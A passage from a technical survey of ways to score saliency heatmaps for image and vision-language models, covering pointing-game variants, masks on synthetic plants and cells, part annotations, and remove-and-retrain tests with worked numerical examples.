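Zhang and colleagues also used the same heatmaps to draw a box around the main object in each of about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and the order of their two versions reversed. They kept the pixels above a threshold, drew the tightest box around them and counted an error if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box was below 0.5. The plain version had an error rate of 38.7%, the lowest of the seven methods compared, while the contrastive version had the second highest, at 57.0%.

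The contrastive maps usually mark only the most distinctive part of an object, because the subtraction removes the rest. Suppose a dog fills a box 100 pixels square and the heatmap marks only its head, 40 pixels square. The peak is a hit in the pointing game, but a box drawn around the head has an IoU of 1,600/10,000, or 0.16, with the dog's box, so it counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method on held-out images, and for the contrastive maps it was zero. At that threshold the box encloses every pixel with a positive score, so no other threshold could have made it larger.

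A third experiment shows the same trade-off. The researchers used the heatmaps to choose which of several hundred candidate regions a phrase in a caption refers to. Over all phrases, the first choice was right 28.5% of the time with the plain version and 26.2% with the contrastive one. For objects that covered less than a quarter of the picture, it was right 15.0% of the time with the plain version and 21.2% with the contrastive one.

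The pointing game was never meant to reward full coverage, so none of this counts against it. It does mean that "localises well" is too vague a description of a heatmap, because different tasks need different maps. You need the contrastive map to find out which of two dogs the network called a terrier, but the plain one to cut the dog out of the picture.

### Counting all of the heat

A single pixel reveals very little about the rest of the heatmap. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, therefore proposed the energy-based pointing game, which measures how much of the heatmap's total lies inside the annotated box. If $L_{ij}$ is the positive score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the result for one image is

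$$\mathrm{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} L_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j)\,\notin\,\text{box}} L_{ij}}$$

Suppose the heatmap for the boat photograph has sixteen cells, and the box around the boat contains the four in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 3 & 3 \\ 4 & \mathbf{12} & \mathbf{8} & 4 \\ 6 & \mathbf{6} & \mathbf{4} & 6 \\ 10 & 10 & 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

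The highest value, 12, is in the box, so this counts as a hit in the original game. But the cells in the box add up to 30 and the others to 70, so the energy-based score is only 30%. Most of the heat is on the water in the bottom row and on the surroundings. A flat heatmap would score 25%, the box's share of the picture.

If one of the cells on the water rises from 10 to 13, the peak moves off the boat and the hit becomes a miss. The energy-based score falls only from 30% to 29%.

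Raatikainen and Rahtu show examples of both problems. In one photograph, the peak for "person" lay on a person, but only 14.7% of the heatmap did. In two others, for "horse" and "boat", the peak narrowly missed the object, though 64.6% and 52.6% of the heat was on it. Their score, the Weighting Game, uses outlines instead of boxes and widens them by a few pixels, because the edge of an object can also influence the classifier.

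The choice of score affects comparisons. On COCO, Raatikainen and Rahtu found that Grad-CAM on ResNet50 scored 38.0% in the original pointing game, while Layer-CAM, a related method, scored 34.2% on a vision transformer. In the Weighting Game they were about equal, at 30.5% and 30.6%, and Layer-CAM was ahead for objects smaller than a tenth of the picture. The ResNet50 heatmaps are coarse and spread out, which doesn't lower the pointing game score as long as the peak is on the object.

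Wang and colleagues used their score to test Score-CAM, a kind of class activation map. Score-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class probability rises when the network is given only the area that the feature map marks. They used 500 ImageNet photographs in which the named class had a single box covering no more than half the picture. On average, 63.7% of Score-CAM's heat fell inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM, 41.3% for plain gradients and 36.3% for RISE.

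RISE came last of eight methods here, yet it did slightly better than Grad-CAM on the same type of network in the rerun of the original game on VOC07. The photographs were different, but the shape of RISE's heatmaps probably explains most of the change in ranking. RISE scores each pixel by averaging the network's output, so the scores are above zero almost everywhere. Its heatmaps can therefore peak on the object and still have most of their heat on the background. Subtracting a constant from such a heatmap would raise its energy-based score without moving the peak, so this version, unlike the original game, depends on where a method sets its zero.

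A test can also use more than one pixel but fewer than all of them. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) considers every pixel above a threshold, which is set so that these pixels hold a chosen share of the heatmap's total. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of Grad-CAM, did better than the paper's own method when that share was below 67% and worse when it was above. The original pointing game and the energy-based one need no threshold.

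Researchers have since used the two scores for other kinds of model, including object detectors. A detector outputs boxes as well as labels, so a heatmap has to explain the object's position too, which makes it easier to defend the demand that the heat fall on the object. *G-CAME* (2023), which introduces a heatmap method for detectors, reports that 98% of the method's peaks lay in the correct box, compared with 86% for D-RISE, an adaptation of RISE. On the energy score, more than 65% of G-CAME's heat lay inside the box, compared with 18.4% for D-RISE.

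*CHiQPM* (2025) uses the energy-based score to compare two bird classifiers instead of two explanation methods. In the Grad-CAM heatmaps, 83.4% of the heat lay on the bird for the paper's own network, against 75.8% for an ordinary one. The paper does not expect 100%, since the outline of a bird helps to identify it and heat on an edge spills over both sides. It takes the higher figure as a sign of more faithful heatmaps. But Grad-CAM may have been equally faithful to both networks, with the ordinary one using more of the background. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also reports both scores, and treats the annotations only as a proxy for the evidence a model uses.

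### Pointing at what a word refers to

A vision-language encoder such as CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption and has no fixed list of classes. An ordinary heatmap can show which parts of the image raise this score, but not which words they go with. For the caption "a dog chasing a ball", it might mark both the dog and the ball.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, score every pair of a word and an image patch. They extend Integrated Gradients to two inputs, starting from a black image and an empty caption, and the scores of all pairs add up to approximately the model's output. Summing the scores over the words of a phrase, such as "a ball", gives a heatmap for that phrase, and both versions of the pointing game then work as before. Moeller and colleagues chose these two tests because neither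 needs a threshold, whereas a test based on IoU would require first turning each heatmap into a box.

They ran the test on about 3,500 pairs of COCO photographs and captions, using only objects that appear once in the photograph. With the original CLIP, 79.0% of the heatmap peaks fell in the correct box, and the median share of heat inside it was 72.3%. For Interaction-CAM, an earlier method for pairs, the figures were 54.6% and 38.6%.

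Moeller and colleagues then kept the method fixed and changed the model. A version of CLIP trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, put 63.3% of its peaks in the right box. After further training on COCO captions, without boxes, it put 83.2% there. They conclude that the model had become better at matching words to regions, which is plausible but assumes the heatmaps are accurate for both models. They also looked at the objects that received less than 20% of the heat. About half of these failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where certain things nearly always appear together, like the faucet and the sink.

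The pointing game can also test models that answer questions about images. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) asks these models about the presence or colour of an object and checks whether the peak of an internal attention map falls on that object. The maps consist of large cells, and a cell counts as part of the object if the object's outline covers at least a quarter of it. The paper uses the game to find which layers produce maps that locate the object, and then to check a way of choosing those layers without annotations.

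Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, changed the game itself so that it scores the pairs directly. They join four ImageNet photographs into a grid, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and write a caption that names between one and four of them. A positive score counts as correct if the word and the patch belong together, and a negative score counts as correct if they don't. The result is the share of correct scores in the total, ignoring signs. Suppose the caption names the banana and the cat, and the scores for each quarter of the grid add up as follows:

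| Word | Banana patches | Cat patches | Tractor patches | Ball patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" | +6 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| "cat" | −2 | +5 | +2 | −1 |

The correct scores are 6, 2 and 1 in the first row and 2, 5 and 1 in the second. They add up to 17 out of 20, so the result is 0.85.

On CLIP with all four objects named, Baniecki and colleagues' method scored 0.86 and Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92. Grad-ECLIP, which produces an ordinary heatmap, scored 0.28, barely above the random baseline of 0.25. The paper concludes that ordinary heatmaps fail a basic check.

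Simple arithmetic accounts for most of that failure. Suppose a method has only one heatmap for the whole image, with no negative scores, and has to use it for every word. Let $s_1$ to $s_4$ be the shares of heat in the four quarters. With all four words in the caption, the result is

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

whatever the heatmap looks like. With three words it cannot exceed 1/3, and with two it cannot exceed 1/2. The low score therefore shows that one heatmap can't answer four questions, and not that it answers its own question badly. With a single object in the caption the comparison is fairer, and the gap is much smaller, at 0.83 for Baniecki and colleagues' method and 0.68 for Grad-ECLIP.

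Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, get around this limit by computing the ordinary heatmap many times with different words hidden. A word's score for a patch is the average change in that patch's heat when the word is restored. With four objects, this raised Grad-ECLIP's result from 0.25 to 0.84 on a larger version of CLIP. With one object, where a single heatmap was already enough, the result rose only from 0.71 to 0.76.

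## The case for measuring coverage of a feature known in advance

Annotators can outline every boat in a photograph without knowing which features a network uses to recognise boats. Oramas and colleagues avoided this problem by rendering their own images of a plant, in which only one property, such as the colour of the flower, differs between classes. A network that tells these classes apart must use that property, so the heatmap should mark where it appears.

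Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ differ only inside a region $M$ and belong to different classes. If a network $f$ labels both correctly, then $f(x) \neq f(x')$. The pixels outside $M$ are the same in both images, so the difference in output must come from $M$, though perhaps from only part of it. This argument doesn't require covering any pixels or deciding what a typical plant looks like. It doesn't work for photographs of boats and horses, because those differ almost everywhere.

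### Why not ask volunteers or use object boxes?

Oramas and colleagues consider user studies expensive and subjective. They also cite evidence that people and networks don't necessarily use the same parts of an image, even when they give the same answer.

The other common approach was to score heatmaps as if they came from an object detector. Oramas and colleagues, who cite the work of Zhang and colleagues as an example, object that this assumes the relevant features belong to the object, like its colour, shape or parts, and ignores the scene around it. They also expect that researchers who tune explanation methods to this score will end up with methods that are good at finding objects.

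In one of their own experiments, they examined a network that predicts which of twelve places, mostly cities, a fashion photograph comes from. The network used the colour of the clothes, the length and colour of the hair and whether the legs were covered, but also colours and textures in the background. A box around the person would therefore leave out some of the features the network used.

### A plant with one part that changes

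The dataset, an8Flower, starts from a 3D model of an eggplant that comes with a modelling program called Anim8or. Oramas and colleagues altered the model to create the classes, in three versions:

| Version | Classes | What separates the classes | What the mask marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| single-6c | 6 | the colour of the flower | the flower |
| double-12c | 12 | one of six colours, on either the flower or the stem | the flower or the stem |
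| part-2c | 2 | balls on the flower or thorns on the stem | the balls or the thorns |

For each class they turned the plant through a full circle and saved 40 views of 300 × 300 pixels. They cut five crops of 250 × 250 pixels from each view, one at each corner and one in the centre, and rotated each crop by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 degrees. That gives

$$40 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}000$$

images per class, or 6,000 for single-6c and 12,000 for double-12c. Every image has its own mask.

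Many of the 1,000 images are near copies of each other, since they come from only 40 views of one plant. This would be a serious flaw in a test of how well a network performs on new images, but it matters less here because the argument about $M$ only requires the network to tell the classes apart. This similarity does limit how far the results apply to crowded photographs.

The twelve-class version, double-12c, is a harder test of an explanation method than single-6c. In single-6c the right answer is always the flower, so a method that marked the flower regardless of what the network did would score well. The same method would be wrong for half the classes in double-12c.

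### Scoring the overlap

A heatmap has a value for every pixel, whereas a mask only has "in" and "out". To compare them, Oramas and colleagues keep the pixels of the heatmap above a threshold $t$ and compute the IoU of this set $H_t$ with the mask $M$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(t) = \frac{|H_t \cap M|}{|H_t \cup M|}$$

Suppose the mask has 400 pixels, the thresholded heatmap has 300, and 240 pixels are in both. Then $300 + 400 - 240 = 460$ pixels are in at least one of them, and the IoU is 240/460, or about 0.52.

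Another threshold would give another number, and the best threshold differs from method to method. Oramas and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation over a range of thresholds, plot the IoU against the threshold and report the area under this curve. If the heatmap in the example has values from 0 to 1, the curve might look like this:

| Threshold | Pixels marked | Marked pixels in the mask | Pixels in either | IoU |
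|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62,500 | 400 | 62,500 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 360 | 1,040 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 240 | 460 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 95 | 405 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.28. So a heatmap that overlaps the mask quite well at its best threshold can still score low, because any heatmap that fades gradually marks too much at low thresholds and too little at high ones. Only a heatmap that is at its maximum throughout the mask and zero elsewhere gets close to 1.

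Unlike both versions of the pointing game, this score penalises a heatmap for marking too little of the feature, just as the IoU penalised a box drawn around only the dog's head. It also penalises marking too much. If the feature covers 400 pixels and the heatmap marks the whole plant, which covers 4,000, the IoU is 400/4,000, or 0.10, even though every marked pixel is on the object.

### From selected filters to a heatmap

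Oramas and colleagues built the dataset partly to test an explanation method of their own. It rests on the idea that only a few of a network's filters matter for any one class, so it first looks for those filters and then shows what they respond to in a given image. The steps are:

1. Run every training image through the network and record how strongly each filter responds. Rescale the responses so that layers with many filters don't dominate.
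2. For each class, find weights that predict from these responses whether an image belongs to the class, with a limit on the total size of the weights.
3. Keep the filters whose weight isn't zero.
4. For a new image, multiply each filter's response by its weight for the predicted class, and choose the filters with the highest products.
5. Run guided backpropagation from each chosen filter down to the pixels.

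The second step solves

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \left\lVert X^\top W - L^\top \right\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \le \mu \ \text{ for every class } j$$

$X$ holds the responses, $L$ holds the labels as zeros and ones, and the first expression is the sum of squared errors. The column $w_j$ of $W$ holds the weights for class $j$, and $\lVert w_j \rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. This limit, known as a lasso constraint, sets most of the weights to exactly zero. With $\mu = 10$, the method kept between 46 and 248 filters, depending on the image collection.

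In the fifth step, Oramas and colleagues also remove the grid pattern that guided backpropagation leaves in the heatmap when a layer moves its filters by more than one pixel at a time. For example, a layer that slides an 11-pixel filter across a 227-pixel image in steps of 4 has $(227-11)/4 + 1 = 55$ positions along each side, while steps of 1 would give 217. During the backward pass, they enlarge the 55 × 55 grid to 217 × 217 by repeating the nearest values, and then proceed as if the step had been 1.

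### Results on an8Flower

They trained a small network of eight layers on each version of the dataset. They split the images into five parts and tested on each part in turn. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually*, a short summary of the work, list the areas under the IoU curve in percent:

| Method | single-6c | double-12c |
|---|---|---|
| Selected filters, repaired guided backpropagation | 22.5 | 23.2 |
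| Selected filters, guided backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Selected filters, enlarged feature maps | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 | 14.6 |

Their full method came first on both versions, but it led the same method without the repair by only 1.2 and 1.3 points. Each of these scores has an error range of 0.6 to 0.8 points either way, so the ranges overlap, though only barely on double-12c.

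The three versions with selected filters use the same filters, so their scores differ only because of how the method draws the heatmap. Replacing guided backpropagation with enlarged feature maps lowers the score by about five points. Adding guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM raises the score by 2.4 points on single-6c and 4.6 on double-12c. All the coarse maps rank below all the detailed ones, so fine detail accounts for much of the score here. A stem is narrow, so a coarse blob over it spills onto the background. This probably explains why Grad-CAM does worse on double-12c while most of the detailed methods hold steady.

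The table is weaker evidence on whether selecting filters helps, because it leaves out the natural comparison, ordinary guided backpropagation from the class score. Oramas and colleagues also point out that their method, unlike the others, has an extra training step and a value $\mu$ to set.

Grad-CAM++ modifies Grad-CAM to improve its localisation. It scored about two points lower than the original on single-6c, and the two were nearly equal on double-12c. This fits the warning that tuning for object detection doesn't necessarily produce better explanations, though results from one method on one plant are weak evidence.

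### Zeroing filters and covering patches

A filter can get a large weight because its response correlates with the class, even if the network's output hardly depends on it. Oramas and colleagues therefore set the selected filters to zero and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. They did this on MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet, an ImageNet subset of cat breeds and wild cats, and the fashion photographs.

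Zeroing the selected filters reduced accuracy more than zeroing filters chosen at random from the same layers. Accuracy fell even further when the selection could draw on every layer and not just the convolutional ones. The researchers conclude that the fully connected layers near the output also contain important information, which methods based on the last convolutional layer would miss.

This is an occlusion test inside the network, and it supports the choice of filters. It can't show that the heatmaps are right, because a filter may matter a great deal even if the picture of what it responds to is misleading.

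The remaining numerical check tests the heatmaps directly. Oramas and colleagues covered patches of the image at random, with higher probability where the heatmap was higher, until they had covered the most relevant 30% of the image. The network's confidence differed by an average of 2% between their heatmaps and those of guided backpropagation. They take this as a sign that their heatmaps stay focused on the relevant features while showing more detail. But their method is a modified form of guided backpropagation, so a small difference is to be expected and does little to distinguish the two methods.

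They also checked whether the heatmap changes with the class. For a photograph of a tabby cat, they compared the heatmap for "tabby" with the one for "jaguar". The jaguar heatmap marked only features that the two animals share. For classes that differ by colour, their heatmaps filled in evenly coloured areas, whereas guided backpropagation tends to follow edges. Both observations come from example images, not a score.

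### Simulated cells with two grades of relevance

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to images of simulated cells. Their masks have three values instead of an8Flower's two: 0.9 for the feature that distinguishes the class, 0.4 for the rest of the cell and 0 for the background. This makes it possible to tell, within a single image, whether an explanation highlights the distinguishing feature or only locates the cell.

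The images fall into ten classes. Three show round cells that are plain or contain a bar or a plus sign, three show rectangular cells with different border colours, and three show round cells with one, three or eight tails. The tenth class contains no cell. A program draws each cell part by part on one of three kinds of background, so it can produce the mask at the same time. Tjoa and Guan trained three networks on 6,400 such images and tested eight explanation methods on another 1,600. The networks correctly classified 95.1% to 98.6% of the test images.

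To score a heatmap, they sort its pixels into bands: strong, moderate, none, and two bands for negative values. A pixel counts as a true positive (TP) only if it lies on the cell and is in the correct band. A marked background pixel or a cell pixel in the wrong band is a false positive (FP), and an unmarked cell pixel is a false negative (FN). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

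Suppose a cell has a border of 100 pixels, which is the distinguishing feature, and a body of 300. A heatmap correctly marks 60 border pixels strongly and 30 body pixels moderately. It also marks 20 body pixels too strongly, marks 10 background pixels, and leaves the other 290 cell pixels unmarked. Precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and recall is 90/380, or 0.24. An IoU would combine the wrongly marked pixels and the missed pixels into one number.

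Tjoa and Guan repeated this for 56 pairs of thresholds. They also plotted recall against the false positive rate, the share of background pixels wrongly marked. This is a version of the ROC curve, a standard way to judge a classifier across all thresholds.

Recall was low for nearly every method on every network. Most heatmaps followed the edges of the cell and left the inside blank. Plain gradient maps on AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks, had the highest recall because they put a broad halo around the cell, but this also produced many false positives. Most methods had poor ROC curves. Tjoa and Guan call deconvolution's apparent lead misleading because its heatmaps have a grid of spots all over the image, which makes the false positive rate high from the start and the curve hard to compare with the others.

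Some of the low recall comes from the scoring method rather than the heatmaps. DeepLift, a method that compares the network's responses with those to a reference image, gave negative values to many pixels on the distinguishing feature. The scoring rule never counts negative values as true positives, and Tjoa and Guan note that using absolute values would have raised recall considerably. Summing the three colour channels is also a problem. For a cell with a red border, guided Grad-CAM sensibly gave positive values in the red channel and negative ones in green and blue, but these partly cancel when added together.

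The moderate band is a bigger problem for the test, because much of the lost recall comes from the body of the cell. If the border distinguishes the class, the network gains little from using the body, so a faithful heatmap could leave the body blank. Requiring moderate values there brings back the pointing game's assumption that the object itself is relevant.

Tjoa and Guan admit that their masks depend on human judgement and that there may be no single correct way to draw them. For example, the plain round cell differs from the cell with a bar only in lacking the bar, and the program marks the plain cell's border as its feature. The colour versions of an8Flower avoid this difficulty because every class has its own coloured part.

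In the 2022 version, Tjoa and Guan add an explanation method called mabCAM, a small classifier with a second output that produces the heatmap. They train this output to reproduce the masks, so a high score would show only that the network has learned to draw masks like those in its training data, not that the class label depends on the pixels in them.

### From planted features to annotated photographs

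Rendered plants and cells are far simpler than the photographs that people use explanation methods on. In *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) extended the measurement of coverage to real photographs by using masks of named parts, such as a bird's beak or a person's hair.

The protocol is meant to compare interpretation methods, which look for the features a network has learned in general. *FICNN* (2023), a survey by the same researchers, distinguishes interpretation from explanation, which concerns a single prediction. They found that each interpretation method was evaluated with a test designed around it, which made the methods hard to compare. The protocol makes each method produce heatmaps for individual images, so that the same score can be used for all of them.

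The photographs show human faces and birds of 70 species. The researchers outlined eleven parts of the birds by hand, including the head, each eye, each wing and the tail, according to the page of their project *Multimodal Relational Interpretation for Deep Models*. A threshold turns each heatmap into a set of marked pixels, and the IoU of this set with each part's mask measures its coverage of that part. The part with the highest IoU becomes the heatmap's label, such as "beak".

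To sum up many heatmaps, they use a weighted average IoU. For a part $j$ and a method $z$, let $U_j^z$ be the list of IoU values above a fixed minimum. The score is

$$\mathrm{WAIoU}_j^z = \frac{\sum_{u \in U_j^z} u}{\sum_{z'} \lvert U_j^{z'} \rvert}$$

where the sum in the denominator counts the values above the minimum for all the methods in the comparison. Suppose method A has 30 heatmaps that cover the beak well enough, with a mean IoU of 0.5, and method B has 10 with a mean of 0.7. Then A scores $15/40 = 0.375$ and B scores $7/40 = 0.175$. The weighting is meant to reward a method that finds the part often and not just precisely.

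One drawback is that a method's score depends on the other methods tested. If a third method with 40 heatmaps above the minimum is added, the scores of A and B are halved, although neither method has changed. The ranking for a given part stays the same, because all the methods share the denominator. But WAIoU scores are not comparable between studies that tested different methods.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also studied how to choose the threshold. They set it so that a given proportion of the brightest pixels counts as marked, and tried ten proportions from 0.01 to 0.1. They calculated the threshold either separately for each heatmap or once for all heatmaps from the same combination of filters. The shared threshold gave better coverage, probably because an individual threshold marks about the same area in every image, even those to which the filters barely respond.

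The best proportion varied widely across methods and datasets. On ResNet50, it was 0.01 on faces and 0.1 on birds for one method, and 0.09 on faces and 0.01 on birds for another. Any single proportion would have favoured some methods over others, so the comparison used each method's best value. Using the area under the curve on an8Flower avoids having to choose a proportion because it averages over thresholds, but it includes thresholds that no user would pick.

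The comparison covered three methods on three networks and two sets of photographs, one of birds and one of faces. VEBI is the filter selection method of Oramas and colleagues. ProtoPNet is a network that classifies an image by comparing its patches with learned examples. The third method looks for recurring "topics" in the last convolutional layer. VEBI had the best coverage in four of the six combinations of network and photographs. The topic method did badly on birds but was competitive on faces.

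This version of VEBI differs from the one that ranked first on an8Flower. To compare the methods fairly, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas restricted it to the last convolutional layer. They also replaced guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, partly because Grad-CAM had done better in checks of whether heatmaps depend on the network. Grad-CAM had scored lower on an8Flower than the methods with guided backpropagation, so a good coverage score was evidently not enough to make them keep guided backpropagation.

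In the supplement to the protocol, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas show the heatmaps with the highest and lowest coverage. For the bird photographs, the highest-coverage heatmaps mark the bird or parts of it, and the lowest-coverage ones mark the foliage behind it. A bird classifier may well use foliage, since species live in different habitats. No one controlled what separates the classes in these photographs, so the masks show where the beak is but not whether the network depends on it. The argument about two images that differ only inside $M$ therefore no longer applies, and low coverage can again mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the network uses the background.

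Later work mostly uses this kind of mask. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), which covers networks like ProtoPNet, keeps the top 5% of pixels in each heatmap and divides the number that fall on the object by the size of the object. Heatmaps of large objects therefore can't score well. If a bird fills 40% of the picture, a heatmap whose top pixels all fall on the bird scores only 5/40, or 0.125. *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* (2024) also scores heatmaps against masks of parts, and suggests that segmentation models could draw these masks automatically. That would remove most of the annotation work, but someone would still have to find out which parts the classifier uses.

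## Does a drop in the output show that the covered region mattered?

If covering the hull with a grey square lowers the boat score, the network may have been using the hull, or it may be responding to the square. A photograph with a grey square in it is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the photographs the network trained on.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) documents this problem. One of its examples, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, is a photograph of a flatworm with various regions removed. The network labelled it a crossword puzzle, an understandable mistake given the pattern of the holes. The flatworm score must have fallen, but the drop is little evidence of which parts of the flatworm mattered. Blacking out pixels generally pushed predictions towards unrelated classes. LIME, which builds its heatmaps from such images, produced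 maps indistinguishable from random ones.

A vision transformer can run without the covered patches, and the paper found that leaving them out greatly reduced the bias. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so the covered pixels must be given other values.

### Retraining the network on the covered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed making the covered images familiar. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works like this:

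1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those ranked highest in the heatmap, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five such networks.

Lower accuracy indicates a better heatmap. Hooker and colleagues used this test on 18 explanation methods across three large image collections, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels.

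An experiment that replaced pixels at random supports retraining the network on altered images before measuring the drop in accuracy. The original ImageNet network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because the images were so unlike those it was trained on.

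The explanation methods gave surprising results, which the table shows as percent accuracy on ImageNet after retraining. For the last column, Hooker and colleagues kept the highest-ranked pixels and replaced the rest, so a higher number is better in that column.

| Order of pixels | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
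| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |

Three well-known methods do worse on the removal test than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, beats all three by more than 50 points. But if the test keeps each method's top pixels instead of removing them, SmoothGrad-Squared does no better than random choice, and guided backpropagation moves from last place to first. Hooker and colleagues preferred the removal test because it separates the methods more clearly.

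The shape of the removed area probably explains much of this. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tends to remove whole objects, while the simpler methods remove scattered pixels. A retrained network can often use neighbouring pixels to make up for a missing pixel, but not for a whole missing object such as a bird.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the effect of the removed region's shape alone. They removed half of each photograph in a collection of bird images, either as scattered random pixels or as a single randomly placed rectangle. The retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when scattered pixels were removed and 28.2% when a rectangle was removed. Neither method used information about the network, so a lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better heatmap.

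Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads out the highest values improved it in 74. A method can therefore rank higher on ROAR without explaining the network any better. Some of the differences were small, though, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

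### Is the retrained network still the one to explain?

ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, not of the original network that the heatmaps describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network too.

Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show why it matters whether the model is retrained. Each data point consists of sixteen numbers. Four contain a weak signal that determines the label, and the same random disturbance is added to all sixteen. They used the worst possible ranking, which puts the twelve numbers that have no signal first, and removed numbers in that order from the input of a linear model. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but when the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone.

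They conclude that retraining gives the right answer. But the twelve numbers are useful to the original model because they contain the disturbance without the signal. The model can use them to subtract the disturbance from the other four, much as an engineer might use a second microphone to remove a hum. Covering them removes this correction, so the fall in accuracy without retraining shows that the original model depends on them. The retrained model has learned to solve the task without the correction. Retraining therefore shows which numbers a model needs for the task, which can differ from the ones this model depends on.

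Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found another reason for ROAR's odd results. ROAR leaves pixels with negative scores, which count against the class, until last. Suppose wheels appear in 300 photographs of cars and 100 of trucks, and the network treats them as evidence for "car". The heatmaps give the wheels high scores in the car photographs and negative scores in the truck photographs, so ROAR removes the wheels from the cars and leaves them on the trucks. The chance that a photograph with a wheel shows a truck rises from 25% to 100%. The retrained network can then recognise trucks easily, so the heatmaps get a bad rating even though they were right.

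Cai and colleagues suggest either ignoring the sign and removing the pixels with the largest absolute values, or keeping the highest-ranked pixels, as in the last column of the table. Instead of retraining the whole network, they start from the original one, freeze its hidden layers and retrain only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this takes about a hundredth of the computation. Freezing the hidden layers also partly answers the objection that the test examines a different network, because those layers still extract the same features.

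Under ROAR, every method Cai and colleagues tested on three small image collections did worse than random. When they kept the top pixels instead, Integrated Gradients always ranked first. They count this in favour of their test because Integrated Gradients has the best theoretical foundation of the three methods compared. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because a test is meant to find out whether the theory works in practice. In the table above, keeping the top pixels with full retraining put guided backpropagation ahead of Integrated Gradients, even though guided backpropagation's maps barely change when the network loses its trained weights.

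Unexpectedly, Integrated Gradients was hardly distinguishable from random in their test on a transformer trained on ImageNet. One possible reason is that effects cancel along its path from the reference image. For example, the gradient of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ is zero everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the path avoids this, and the noisy version did much better.

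### When the outline of the hole reveals the class

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out early on. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole there. The retrained network can use the position of the hole to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays perfect and the heatmap gets the worst possible score.

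The effect on real images is large. Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to train a network on black-and-white masks that showed only the outlines of the covered regions. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

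$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

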